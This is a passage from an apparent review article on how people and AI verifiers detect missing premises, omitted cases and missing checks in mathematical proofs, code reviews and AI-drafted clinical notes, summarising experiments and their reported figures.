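4. If a step passes both checks but one of its premises is wrong, the program labels it an accumulation error.

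Suppose the first step of a solution is that 3 trays of 12 rolls make 38 rolls, and the second is that 38 rolls at $2 each cost $76. The first step is a mathematical error. The second is an accumulation error, because the multiplication is correct but uses the wrong number of rolls from the first step.

The table shows how often two models labelled steps correctly in solutions to grade-school problems. All of these solutions had wrong final answers. For comparison, the models also labelled each step after reading everything before it.

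| Verifier and what it saw | Correct steps | New errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, listed premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, listed premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The largest gains are for accumulation errors, which the program finds by following the links between steps. The gains for new errors are smaller, and the models rejected more correct steps. On harder competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 96% of the steps in sound solutions when given everything and 78% when given only the premises. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse overall on those problems with the new method. If a model leaves a premise off its list, a correct step can look unsupported.

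The method's weakness for our purposes is that every premise listed must be an earlier step. For "√n tends to infinity", the model can list only "√n increases". By Mukherjee and colleagues' definition, the list should be enough to verify the step, but here no list of earlier steps is enough. The algorithm has no separate outcome for this case, so the model passes on whatever list it has, and the third stage has to detect the gap.

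That stage, as they describe it, tests for consistency, which is too weak. "√n tends to infinity" is consistent with "√n increases", since both are true. Increasing never rules out tending to infinity, so a verifier applying the test literally would also accept that 1 − 1/n tends to infinity because it increases. The verifier needs to check whether the step *follows* from the listed premises alone. The counterexample 1 − 1/n then makes the gap obvious, provided that the verifier doesn't also use its own knowledge that √n is unbounded.

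None of the error labels is specific to missing premises, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this would work. Testing it by deleting steps might overstate how well models find gaps that occur naturally, because the models labelled steps more accurately in solutions with deliberately inserted errors than in solutions that had gone wrong naturally. On the grade-school problems, GPT-4o's accuracy was 87% with inserted errors and 65% with natural ones.

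Reviewers could also look for the missing premise outside the text. Eunji Park proposes collecting the dependencies of many reviewed proofs to find which results mathematicians usually use together. If most proofs that go from "increasing" to "tends to infinity" also use "unbounded", software could suggest that a reviewer look for it. The proposal has no results yet, and a proof that departs from the usual pattern may be clever rather than incomplete.

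### How much should the verifier see?

Fang and colleagues, who devised the number triangles, organise checking around a dependency graph, in which arrows lead from each statement to the statements that rely on it. The verifier checks a statement only after checking everything it relies on. A statement passes if all its premises have passed and it follows from them. The verifier stops at the first failure. The graph can't contain loops, which rules out circular arguments whose steps all look fine on their own.

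For the triangles, the verifier saw only the two numbers in each sum. But Fang and colleagues considered it too risky to extract such short lists of premises from ordinary prose. On ProcessBench, the benchmark of mostly easier worked solutions, they instead had the verifier check a paragraph at a time with all the earlier, already approved paragraphs in view. On its competition problems, Qwen2.5-72B scored 75.2 this way, 66.5 with premise-augmented chains and 60.7 when it read the whole solution at once. (They took the middle figure from Mukherjee and colleagues' published reply to reviewers instead of running the method themselves.)

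On olympiad problems, too, step-by-step checking caught more errors but raised more false alarms. Llama 3.3 70B located the first error in 57% of flawed solutions, up from 31% when it read each solution as a whole, while its false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 35%.

Telling a model to go step by step is not enough. In the triangle experiment, models checking a whole triangle were already instructed to examine each equation individually. Their written reasoning looked as if they had done so, but they still missed the errors.

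Showing the verifier all the earlier paragraphs is a sensible way to avoid false alarms from incomplete lists, but it may be worse at exposing gaps, because the verifier never has to identify which earlier statement supports the current one. The same is true of a reader who can see the whole √n proof.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a compromise in which a language model rewrites a proof as a set of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument connecting them. The verifier then checks one module at a time. If the argument uses a lemma from another module, it must first establish that lemma's premises.

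In one example, an AI-written olympiad solution had shown that a set of numbers could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The rewritten version put the proved statement next to the one the lemma needed, and the verifier caught the difference.

The method also did somewhat better on the 24 errors that referees had found in AI solutions to the First Proof problems. With the method, GPT-5.5 found about 16 of them in a single run, compared with about 13 when it read the original proofs. About three-quarters of its reports matched a real error in both cases. A difference of about three errors is only weak evidence that the method helps.

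A comparison on Hard2Verify suggests that much of the method's benefit comes from writing down the premises, and less from reading the proof in pieces. Checking the original steps one at a time did worse than checking the modules, whether or not the verifier was given the rest of the solution. Reading the rewritten proof in one go also did better than reading the original in one go.

Rewriting can itself hide gaps. A model that turns the √n line into a module may add "√n is unbounded" to the premises because the argument needs it, and the verifier will then approve a more complete proof than the student wrote. To guard against this, the method includes an optional stage in which a model compares the rewritten proof with the original and corrects any differences.

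### Accounting for every change

In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) describe a system aimed at hidden premises. It rewrites a solution as a series of lists, each containing everything established so far. Anything new on a list needs a citation, a computation or a fact stated in the problem to justify it. AI judges then check whether the justification covers the whole change, including any conditions it depends on.

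In the √n proof, the first list contains "√n increases" and the next adds "√n tends to infinity". The natural theorem to cite for this step is that an increasing sequence with no upper bound tends to infinity. Only the first of its two conditions, that the sequence increases, is on the list. A judge can find the missing premise by comparing the theorem with the list, without thinking of M². If the system cites a false theorem that omits the second condition, the judge can reject the citation.

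Saldivar and Slivinski tested this on 95 arguments from 15 fields, each with one error that a model had planted. GPT-5.5 acted as judge in both conditions.

| Planted error | Caught step by step | Caught reading the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
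| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The researchers had predicted this pattern, because a hidden premise becomes visible only when someone has to account for the change, whereas an arithmetic error is visible in either format. The result is the most direct evidence that the form of checking matters for missing premises in particular, since the same model with the same tools did no better on arithmetic.

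However, the system is very cautious. In a separate test on 185 expert-level questions, an AI model answered 155 correctly, and the system declined to certify 58 of those answers. The 105 answers it did certify were no more likely to be right than the 105 in which a judge reading whole answers had the most confidence (91% and 92%). The gain on planted premises may therefore not carry over to ordinary use, where hidden premises are only one of many kinds of error.

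The method also can't catch an error that doesn't show up in the lists. If the first list has "at least" where the problem has "at most", every later change may still be well justified. A separate judge compares the first list with the problem, but it can miss a subtle misreading.

### Writing out the justification

A verifier can also try to complete each step itself. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, calls this elaboration. The verifier writes a more detailed version of the step that reaches the same conclusion by the same route, and suspects a gap if it can't. It has to sort everything it uses into three groups:

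- Local context consists of definitions, assumptions and results from the proof itself, as long as they still apply. An assumption made for one case no longer applies in the next.
- Outside knowledge consists of substantial results from the literature or common knowledge in the field. Each needs a proof or a precise source, and the verifier must explain why it applies.
- Background rules consist of routine logic and algebra.

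Every step starts as *open*. It becomes *verified* when the verifier has completed the elaboration and supported all the outside knowledge in it. It becomes *flawed* only if the verifier can point to something specific, such as a false statement or a theorem whose conditions don't hold. The verifier then re-examines the supposed flaw and reopens the step if the objection was only about wording or an unstated convention. The verifier can also split an open step into smaller ones.

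The verifier accepts the proof when it has verified every step and rejects it when it has confirmed a flaw. Failing to justify a step doesn't count as confirming a flaw, but the verifier also rejects the proof if it resumes work five times in a row without verifying or splitting a step.

For √n, the local context is "√n increases". The verifier needs outside knowledge to conclude from this that √n tends to infinity. If it writes "every increasing sequence tends to infinity", it will find no proof or source, and the statement is false, since 1 − 1/n increases but stays below 1. Adding the word "unbounded" makes the statement true, but the verifier must then show that √n is unbounded. It can do this in one line, since √n > M whenever n > M² for any positive M.

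If the verifier adds a line to complete a step, it is unclear whether it should mark the step as verified. Sun's instructions allow the verifier to prove the outside results it uses but forbid it to replace the author's inference with a different argument, and the extra line could count as either. *ProofFlow* (2025) applies a similar restriction when translating proofs into Lean, by letting each step use only the earlier results that the original proof used there. Without this restriction, an automatic prover may bypass the gap by proving the step from other results.

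If √n is replaced with 1 − 1/n, the conclusion is false, so no elaboration can succeed. Elaboration can therefore distinguish a missing step, which the verifier can supply, from a missing premise, which it can't.

Checking a derivation step by step has an advantage over waiting for a verifier to notice that something is absent. In the answer-key experiments by Chen and colleagues, reviewers had to think of the missing item with nothing to prompt them. A step-by-step verifier has a definite task, and the point where it gets stuck shows roughly where the problem is. It can reject the proof without identifying the missing premise. But it may also get stuck because it lacks the necessary mathematical knowledge.

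Elaboration uses the same gap-filling ability that leads readers to overlook omissions, but it leaves a written record. Someone overseeing the verifier can see what it had to add, which a verdict of "verified" alone would not show.

### The test on 21 proofs

Sun tested the method on 21 proofs of First Proof problems, of which experts considered 11 valid and 10 invalid. The table gives averages over three runs. A rejection counted only if the verifier also identified a faulty step.

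| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4, elaboration | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Reading the whole proof caught about 8 of the 10 invalid proofs, and elaboration caught all 10. But elaboration failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. It judged no more proofs correctly overall than plain sentence-by-sentence reading did, because it caught one more invalid proof but accepted one fewer valid one.

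The sample is tiny, and all three runs used the same proofs. A verifier that missed a quarter of all invalid proofs would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time. The conference version of the paper, *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, says more cautiously that the comparison "suggests" that elaboration and control over outside sources are indispensable, but even this is hard to reconcile with a tie at 18.

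The invalid proof that only elaboration caught is also a poor example of an omission, because its false step was written out. The proof came from Aletheia, a Google mathematics agent, and concerned the Euler characteristic. For finite shapes, this number doubles when each point of a shape is replaced by two. The proof asserted that the same rule held for certain infinite shapes, which is false. The verifier caught the error because it had to find support for the rule.

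The three valid proofs are more relevant. The verifier found unstated premises in all three, but these findings were counted as errors because experts would have supplied the premises. One proof assumed that a certain group was linear, meaning roughly that matrices can represent it. Experts take this for granted for the groups in question, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it. The other two proofs divided by numbers that are never zero in practice, but that the stated conditions allowed to be zero. When Sun gave the verifier a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions for the proof about the group, it accepted the proof.

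A much simpler method did even better. Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" instead of asking whether each proof was correct, and Gemini judged all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen discussions of these problems during training, which is plausible because they had been public for months. But Park and colleagues also found that a judge caught far more omissions when the question mentioned them, so the wording may also have helped. Separating the two effects would require testing on new, unpublished proofs.

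### Sending the gap back to the author

Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline does almost the opposite of elaboration. They instruct the verifier to report critical errors and justification gaps without correcting or filling them, and the model that wrote the solution has to respond.

Before the first check, the model tries to improve its own solution, which gives it a second reasoning budget. An optional review removes mistaken complaints from each verifier report. If the model disagrees with a complaint when revising the solution, it may reword the passage to prevent a misunderstanding. Checking and revision repeat, and the solution is accepted only if it passes five checks.

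In the √n example, the verifier reports that an increasing sequence need not be unbounded, labels this a justification gap and assumes the conclusion for now. The author adds the line about M², and the next check finds nothing wrong. If the sequence is 1 − 1/n, the author can't supply such a line, because the sequence is bounded, and the solution never passes. The attempted repair shows whether the gap was serious, much as the referees' questions did for Wiles's proof.

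The pipeline works well for producing proofs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When the same models instead chose the best of 32 attempts, they scored between 21% and 38%. In an independent test on a university competition, the pipeline raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

These results don't measure how well the verifier finds gaps. Huang and Yang say it seldom misses critical errors, but this is an impression from long use. They make no such claim about justification gaps. A better author also needs less checking, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the verifier's reports.

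Requiring five clean checks does little to catch a missing premise that the verifier itself assumes. Repeated revision may make this worse, because the author revises the solution until the verifier stops reporting errors, and the errors most likely to remain are those it can't detect. *Pseudo-Formalization* cites work by Dang and colleagues on what they call a cognitive well, a failure of this kind in which the grader overlooks the same basic mistake in a whole family of proofs. Their remedy was to extract key lemmas and check them without the surrounding proof.

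Several newer systems use the same cycle. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), one of them, Aletheia, has separate agents for writing, verifying and revising, and extended the approach from olympiad problems to research. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that a model's proofs improved as it repeatedly revised them in response to its own criticism. However, the experiment measured quality by a vote among 32 runs of the project's own verifier, so any kind of error the verifier consistently misses would not have shown up.

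*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) separates writing, reviewing and verifying because models often fail to correct themselves without a reliable outside signal. Its reviewer has to give evidence and request specific revisions. *ReasFlow* (2026), a system for applied mathematics, is stricter and rejects a proof if any step lacks an explicit justification. In case studies, this caught hidden assumptions and mishandled boundary cases, but the case studies don't measure how many it missed.

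### When the gap belongs to no single step

Consider a "proof" that n² − 1 is divisible by 3 for every whole number n:

1. If n leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, then n² also leaves remainder 1, so n² − 1 is divisible by 3.
2. If n leaves remainder 2, then n² leaves the same remainder as 4, which is 1, so n² − 1 is divisible by 3.

Both steps are correct, and neither has a missing premise. But the proof omits the multiples of 3, and the claim is false for them. For example, if n = 3, then n² − 1 = 8. Someone who checks only the two steps will approve the proof. Elaboration also misses this gap, because the verifier can fully justify both steps and there is no third step that it would fail to justify.

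The remedy is to treat the theorem itself as a step. Lamport's format ends each level of a proof with a step, labelled Q.E.D., that derives the goal from the steps above it. Here that step would be "by steps 1 and 2, n² − 1 is divisible by 3 for every n", and a verifier checking it against those two steps would find that they don't cover every n. A dependency graph can do the same if it includes the final claim, with arrows from all the cases.

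A verifier also has to check whether the cases are exhaustive. Problem 6, the one Huang and Yang's pipeline failed to solve, asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that will cover a grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt included the false claim that every tile lies either wholly to the left or wholly to the right of the uncovered squares. A tile that spans several rows can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in another. The attempt left out such tiles, and every later step depended on their absence.

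*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system in which many AI agents work on research problems, adds a final check for faults of this kind. After some agents review the parts of a proof, others check the complete proof against the original problem, with access to the earlier reviews. They look for omitted cases, lemmas used under the wrong assumptions, definitions that change between sections and conclusions that don't match the question. A single concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, even if many reviewers approve it. *TCSAlgBench* reverses the order, with prompts for checking a proof's structure before its details. Its verifier for proof search is also explicitly instructed to look for unstated hypotheses.

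Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested a verifier that first checks the entire proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error. Compared with a single reading of the whole proof, this raised GPT-5-mini's detection rate from about 66% to 82% on 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 8% to 15%. The method was more efficient than repeatedly reading the whole proof or reading it once in small pieces.

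Some of those apparent false alarms caught real errors. Huang and colleagues looked at 20 solutions that the graders had marked as fully correct and GPT-5-mini had rejected. They judged that 10 contained a critical error or a leap that would be hard to repair, 6 had only minor faults, and in the other 4 the model's objection made no sense.

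## Does listing what must be present help a reviewer see what is absent?

The false proof about n² − 1 left out the multiples of 3, and even careful checking of its two written steps would not have revealed this. A reviewer who first wrote down "remainder 0, remainder 1, remainder 2" and then looked for each case in the proof would have found the omission in seconds. This method, called list-then-check, replaces one open question (is anything missing?) with several closed ones (is remainder 0 here?). It also gets around the problem Chen and colleagues described, that a reviewer can only ask about items it can name.

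Most of the evidence comes from outside mathematics. Code review is a good place to start because what is missing from code is often a check. Programmers also often have a specification, which describes what the program should do and can serve as the list.

### Reading code against a specification

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, a report they published as a journal paper in 1987, compared three ways of finding faults in programs. They recruited 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. Each person examined three short programs and used a different method on each:

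- Code readers worked out what each part of the program did, combined the parts into a description of the whole, and compared that description with the specification.
- Functional testers chose inputs from the specification, ran the program without seeing its code, and compared the output with what the specification required.
- Structural testers chose inputs by reading the code, so as to run every statement at least once. They received the specification only after they had finished choosing.

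The study's four programs had 34 faults, and Basili and Selby classed ten of them as omissions. For example, one program never checked whether two records had the same key.

| Method | Omissions found | Faults in existing code found |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 55.8% | 54.3% |
| Functional testing | 61.0% | 53.5% |
| Structural testing | 39.2% | 44.3% |

Structural testing was worse at finding both kinds of fault, but the difference was about twice as large for omissions. In 44% of cases, a structural tester found no omissions. This makes sense, because running every statement can't reveal a statement that nobody wrote. The professionals' tests ran 97% of the statements on average, and people whose tests ran more statements did not find more faults.

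One of the omissions was in a graph-plotting program that ignored any point with a negative y-value. Someone reading only the code might see nothing wrong. A functional tester who tries such a point gets a graph without it, although the specification requires the point to be plotted.

The code readers and functional testers found omissions at least as often as they found wrong code. In Park and colleagues' study, people who read an AI model's moral reasoning were only about half as good at noticing omissions as contradictions. Having a specification could plausibly explain the difference, but the two studies also differ in almost every other way. There were also only ten omissions, individual results varied greatly, and Basili and Selby's measures did not include false alarms.

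### A missing check that leaves no trace

Without a list, a reviewer has to notice what is missing some other way. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a change to a program for managing employees' holidays. Each person saw one of two versions, both of which failed to check something a user had typed in.

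In the first version, the program pasted the user's text straight into a database query. An attacker could type query language instead of an employee number and make the database do something else. Programmers call this textbook security flaw SQL injection.

In the second version, employees could buy extra days of holiday, and the program multiplied the number of days by a price. Nothing stopped an employee from buying −5 days and receiving money. The bank-transfer function had the same fault.

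| | SQL injection | Negative days |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 | 14 of 66 |
| Found only after a warning | 13 of 28 | 7 of 52 |
| Never found | 15 of 80 | 45 of 66 |

65% of reviewers found the first flaw unprompted, but only 21% found the second. Reviewers of the second version weren't less careful, since 56% of them found an ordinary bug that Braz and colleagues had planted in both versions, compared with 49% of those who reviewed the first version.

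Both flaws are missing checks, and the same kind of repair fixes both. But SQL injection leaves a visible sign, the line that pastes text into a query, which many reviewers had learned to suspect. Multiplying days by a price looks harmless. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the visible sign and how much from SQL injection being well known.

After the first review, Braz and colleagues told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. The hint helped nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative days. Some of the people it didn't help decided that the ordinary bug must be the vulnerability they had been told about.

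The warning may also have helped less than these figures suggest, because nobody looked a second time without one. Every version had a flaw, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated.

Something similar seems to happen in real projects. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compares 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system, with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch defects they could recognise from a few lines, such as a call to an unsafe function. Failures to validate input were among the defects they were more likely to miss.

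### Do checklists help?

The obvious remedy is to give reviewers a checklist. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Less is More* by randomly assigning 150 people to four groups. Everyone reviewed a website's user registration code, which had two security flaws: an error message that copied private data into a log file, and the use of MD5, an outdated method of scrambling passwords.

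| Instructions | Log message found | MD5 found |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Reviewers told to look for security problems found more of them. If we pool the two flaws and the three groups that had this instruction, the share found was 54%, about four and a half times as high as the 12% found without it. The paper describes these reviewers as "eight times more likely" to find a vulnerability, but that figure compares odds.

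The checklists produced no measurable improvement, even though both had items that pointed to the two flaws and the shorter one had only items relevant to this code. With groups of about 40, however, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 10 or even 20 percentage points. Earlier studies of checklists in code inspection, which Braz and colleagues summarise, had mixed results.

Reviewers' comments suggest some reasons. A few read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it. Others reached the right item but didn't know enough to answer it. One had looked at the choice of MD5 and judged it a good one. Even with a checklist item on whether the hashing method is safe, a reviewer still needs to know which methods are safe.

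This experiment is less relevant to omissions than it first appears, because both flaws were visible in what the reviewers read. A reviewer could find MD5 by reading the line that named it. The instruction alone made many people suspicious of such lines, so a checklist had less room to help. A checklist might have helped more with the negative days, where no line looks suspicious and an item such as "can any quantity be negative?" would have named the missing check, but nobody tested that combination.

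### AI reviewers and unmet requirements

An AI model that writes code can stop before finishing the task, so a reviewer has to look for missing work as well as false claims. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) makes this point and tests whether six AI reviewers, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, notice when work is missing. Some test cases are real patches that still fail the project's official test. Others are correct patches from which the researchers removed a known piece.

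The paper's main argument is that whether a weak reviewer can audit a strong coding agent depends on the evidence it has for its verdict, not only on its size. One form of evidence is an organised summary of the changed code, the requirements and the work that might be missing. The summary isn't independently checked, so a mistake in it could mislead the reviewer. Another form is a set of automatically generated tests, which the researchers keep only if they fail on the program before the patch. Each test works like an item on a checklist, because if it still fails after the patch, there is a good chance that the patch lacks something.

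Even with a list of requirements, AI reviewers often report omissions where there are none. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports that models frequently said correct code failed to meet its stated requirements. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes how this can happen when a model infers an unstated constraint and then faults the code for violating it.

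A reviewer told to stick to the list can miss real errors. A specification for the holiday program might say only that the cost is the number of days multiplied by the price. A reviewer who held the code to exactly that would approve a program that does the multiplication correctly but lets someone buy −5 days. The rule against buying −5 days is itself an unstated constraint, but any employer would want it, and the reviewer has to tell it apart from the unstated constraints that no employer would want.

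### Listing the facts in a consultation

The clearest test of list-then-check uses medical notes. AI scribes draft a doctor's note from a recorded consultation, and published audits have found that omissions are their most common kind of error. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Sebastian Fox and three colleagues tested whether AI judges can find these omissions when given both the note and a transcript of the consultation.

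The researchers started with notes they had repaired to include every important fact on a list drawn from the transcript. They used these to make 293 notes with one fact removed and 202 with one fact added or altered. They built eight judges by varying three things: whether the instructions mentioned completeness as well as accuracy, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score, and whether it judged once or eight times.

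The first measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below the intact one. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

Outside an experiment, a judge has to decide whether to flag a note when no intact version is available for comparison. The two judges that caught the most omissions flagged about 40% and 42% of the incomplete notes, but they also flagged 32% of the intact ones. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the incomplete notes and 6.5% of the intact ones.

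Conventional improvements didn't make the judges usable. Asking eight times helped only slightly. For the judge that Fox and colleagues' own company uses, adding an instruction to report omissions raised the detection rate from 13% to 26% without increasing false alarms, but the false-alarm rate was already 12%. A program that rewrote the instructions and kept the versions that scored best produced no improvement on new notes.

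Listing the facts first worked better. The procedure has four stages:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts. There are about 39 per consultation.
2. Another call to a model removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support, and grades how serious it would be to omit each of the others.
3. A model looks for each fact in the note and reports whether it is there in full, in part or not at all. Facts that seem to be absent get a second look.
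4. The system flags the note if any fact graded as critical is absent.

Suppose the patient mentions an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin and the note leaves it out. The note still reads well, so a judge asked whether anything is missing sees no sign of the omission. The new procedure lists "allergic to clindamycin" as a required item, checks the note for it, and reports that this specific item is missing.

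This procedure caught 24.6% of the omissions (72 of 293) and flagged 2.7% of the intact notes (3 of 112). A second version asked one model, in a single call, to list the facts and then check each one. It flagged any note it scored below 10 out of 10. With a majority vote over three runs, it caught 36.9% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Each call cost about a tenth as much as the four-stage procedure, but it returned only a score, so a person would still have to find what was missing.

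The single call also depended on letting the model reason at length. Given the same instructions without lengthy reasoning, the model caught 23% of omissions and flagged 22% of intact notes. The automatic rewriting program had produced these instructions, but had tested them only on a model that couldn't reason at length and so couldn't carry them out.

### The list or the verdicts?

Fox and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the procedure improved the scores. On a smaller set of notes, a judge with no list scored 0.570 at telling incomplete notes from intact ones. With the list, but still giving one overall score per note, the judge reached 0.634. When the system required a separate verdict on every fact in a similar list, the score was 0.786. The list therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement, and the separate verdicts for the rest.

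More reasoning did not substitute for the list. It raised the score of the judge without the list to 0.670 and the score of the judge with the list to 0.699.

How the verdicts are combined also matters. If the list has 38 facts and the note lacks one, its coverage falls by less than 3 percentage points, a drop that small disagreements about the other 37 can easily hide. When Fox and colleagues averaged the verdicts, they caught only 7.6% of the omissions in this smaller set. When they instead flagged any note missing at least one critical fact, they caught 20.6%, using the same verdicts and with the same false-alarm rate. A grader who marks a proof out of ten has a similar problem, because one missing premise may lower the mark by only a point.

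A list of required facts doesn't help a reviewer find facts that shouldn't be there. Comparing notes by the four-stage procedure's coverage score gave 0.66 on added and altered facts, worse than any of the eight ordinary judges. The single call avoided this problem and scored 0.98. A reviewer who uses list-then-check still needs to read separately for wrong statements.

### Why most of the omissions escaped

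The better of the two methods still missed 63% of the omissions, and the four-stage procedure missed 75%. The four-stage procedure missed so many partly because it ignores absent facts unless it has graded them as critical. Nearly half of the removed facts (142 of 293) were graded below critical in the benchmark, and the procedure caught only 12 of them. When the procedure also flagged absent facts one grade below critical, detection rose to 59.0%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 35.7%, because good notes routinely leave out facts of middling importance.

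Of the removed facts, 57 were still stated elsewhere in the note, including 35 of the less important ones. For example, a finding might be gone from the section on the physical examination but remain in the doctor's reasoning about the diagnosis. The four-stage procedure caught none of these removals, and the single call caught four. Fox and colleagues argue that such removals matter even though the information is still in the note, because it is almost always under a different heading, where a doctor who goes straight to the examination section won't see it. This matters less for proofs, where a premise established on page 2 and used on page 5 is not missing, although the reader may have trouble finding it.

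Even when no such restatement remained, the four-stage procedure caught fewer than half of the critical facts. It presumably left some of the missed facts off its list, graded others too low, and accepted fragments of others as good enough.

The successes also call for caution, because Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, and they designed the procedure they recommend. They disclose this and have released the benchmark, instructions and judgments, apart from material that would reveal commercial products' notes. They also report that the company's existing judge scored only 0.52 on omissions. A doctor who compared ten disagreements between the new procedure and the best ordinary judge sided with the new procedure every time. The doctor was one of the authors, but did not know which was which.

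The test may also favour the four-stage procedure, which begins by having a model list the facts in each transcript. The researchers used the same model in the same way to build the benchmark. However, a cruder version that used different instructions and had the judging model make the list was about as good at ranking incomplete notes below intact ones. This suggests that the similarity between the procedure and the benchmark doesn't explain the whole gain.

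False-alarm rates were higher on notes from real products. On 261 such notes, the four-stage procedure flagged 52% of those with a known omission and 22% of the rest, while the single call flagged 85% and 44%. Real notes leave out many things, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been omissions that an earlier audit had missed. After the researchers reset its threshold for these notes, the single call flagged 32% of those with a known omission at a false-alarm rate of 5%, still better than the best ordinary judge.

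### Where does the list come from?

Fox and colleagues had a transcript containing everything that the note could have left out, but making a good list still took some work. For 19 of 57 real recordings, their first instructions produced lists with serious faults that remained after one round of correction. Revised instructions reduced that number to 4. The cruder version listed about 62 facts per consultation, many of which no doctor would write down, and flagged 98.7% of the intact notes.

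They couldn't use a doctor's own note as the list either. When they had AI models compare 98 clinicians' notes with the transcripts, the models found at least one important discrepancy in every note. A reference solution to a mathematical problem can also have gaps, and, like Heath's longer proof, it can include cases that another proof doesn't need.

A new proof has no transcript, and often no model solution. But a reviewer can still write part of the list before reading the proof, and some of it comes from the definition of what the author is trying to prove. For a proof that a sequence tends to infinity, the definition gives two items to look for:

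- Something must show that the sequence eventually gets above any number M.
- Something must show that it stays there.

In the student's line, "√n increases with n" establishes the second item but nothing establishes the first, so the reviewer can say what is missing without having thought of M². It helps to make the list before reading the line, because someone who reads the line first may fill the gap without noticing. For the same reason, the model that lists the facts in a consultation isn't given the note.

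#### Cases

When a proof works through cases, the reviewer can list the cases independently, as with the remainders on division by 3. Claude Sonnet 4's olympiad solution split a number into a whole part m and a fractional part β, but omitted the case where m is even and β is below 1/3. A reviewer could have drawn a grid with odd and even m down the side and the ranges of β across the top, then marked each case the solution covered. The square for the omitted case would have been empty.

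Listing what must be present works well when the possibilities are finite and someone can show that the list is complete. It works less well when the cases come from the author's own construction. In the tiling problem that Huang and Yang's pipeline failed to solve, Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed that every tile lay wholly to one side of the uncovered squares. A reviewer who took "left" and "right" as the list of cases would have found both and concluded that nothing was missing.

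#### Hypotheses

A theorem's hypotheses provide another list. The reviewer can check where the proof uses each one. Suppose the theorem is that every increasing sequence with no upper bound tends to infinity, and the proof uses only the fact that the sequence increases. Then the same proof would show that 1 − 1/n tends to infinity, when it actually tends to 1, so the proof must be flawed.

An unused hypothesis is only a warning sign, though, because authors sometimes assume more than they need. For example, "If n is odd, then n² + n is even" can be proved without assuming that n is odd, since n² + n equals n(n + 1) and one of two consecutive integers is always even.

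If the proof cites a theorem, the reviewer can also list what that theorem requires. L'Hôpital's rule, for instance, lets a student find the limit of a ratio by differentiating the top and bottom separately. Suppose a student applies it to (x + sin x)/x as x grows. The new ratio is 1 + cos x, which keeps oscillating between 0 and 2, so the student concludes that the original ratio has no limit. But one of the rule's conditions is that the new ratio has a limit, which the student never checked. The conclusion is false, since the original ratio equals 1 + (sin x)/x, which tends to 1.

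Textbooks state these conditions, so the reviewer doesn't have to invent them. Checking for them is much the same as what Saldivar and Slivinski's system does at each step. The check doesn't help when the author relies on a rule without naming it, as the student did in the √n line.

#### Tests

For code, a reviewer can write down what the program must never do and have a computer search for violations. For example, a bank transfer should never increase the sender's balance. Software that tests this rule with thousands of random amounts will soon try a negative one and report that the sender gained money, even if the person who wrote the rule never thought of negative amounts.

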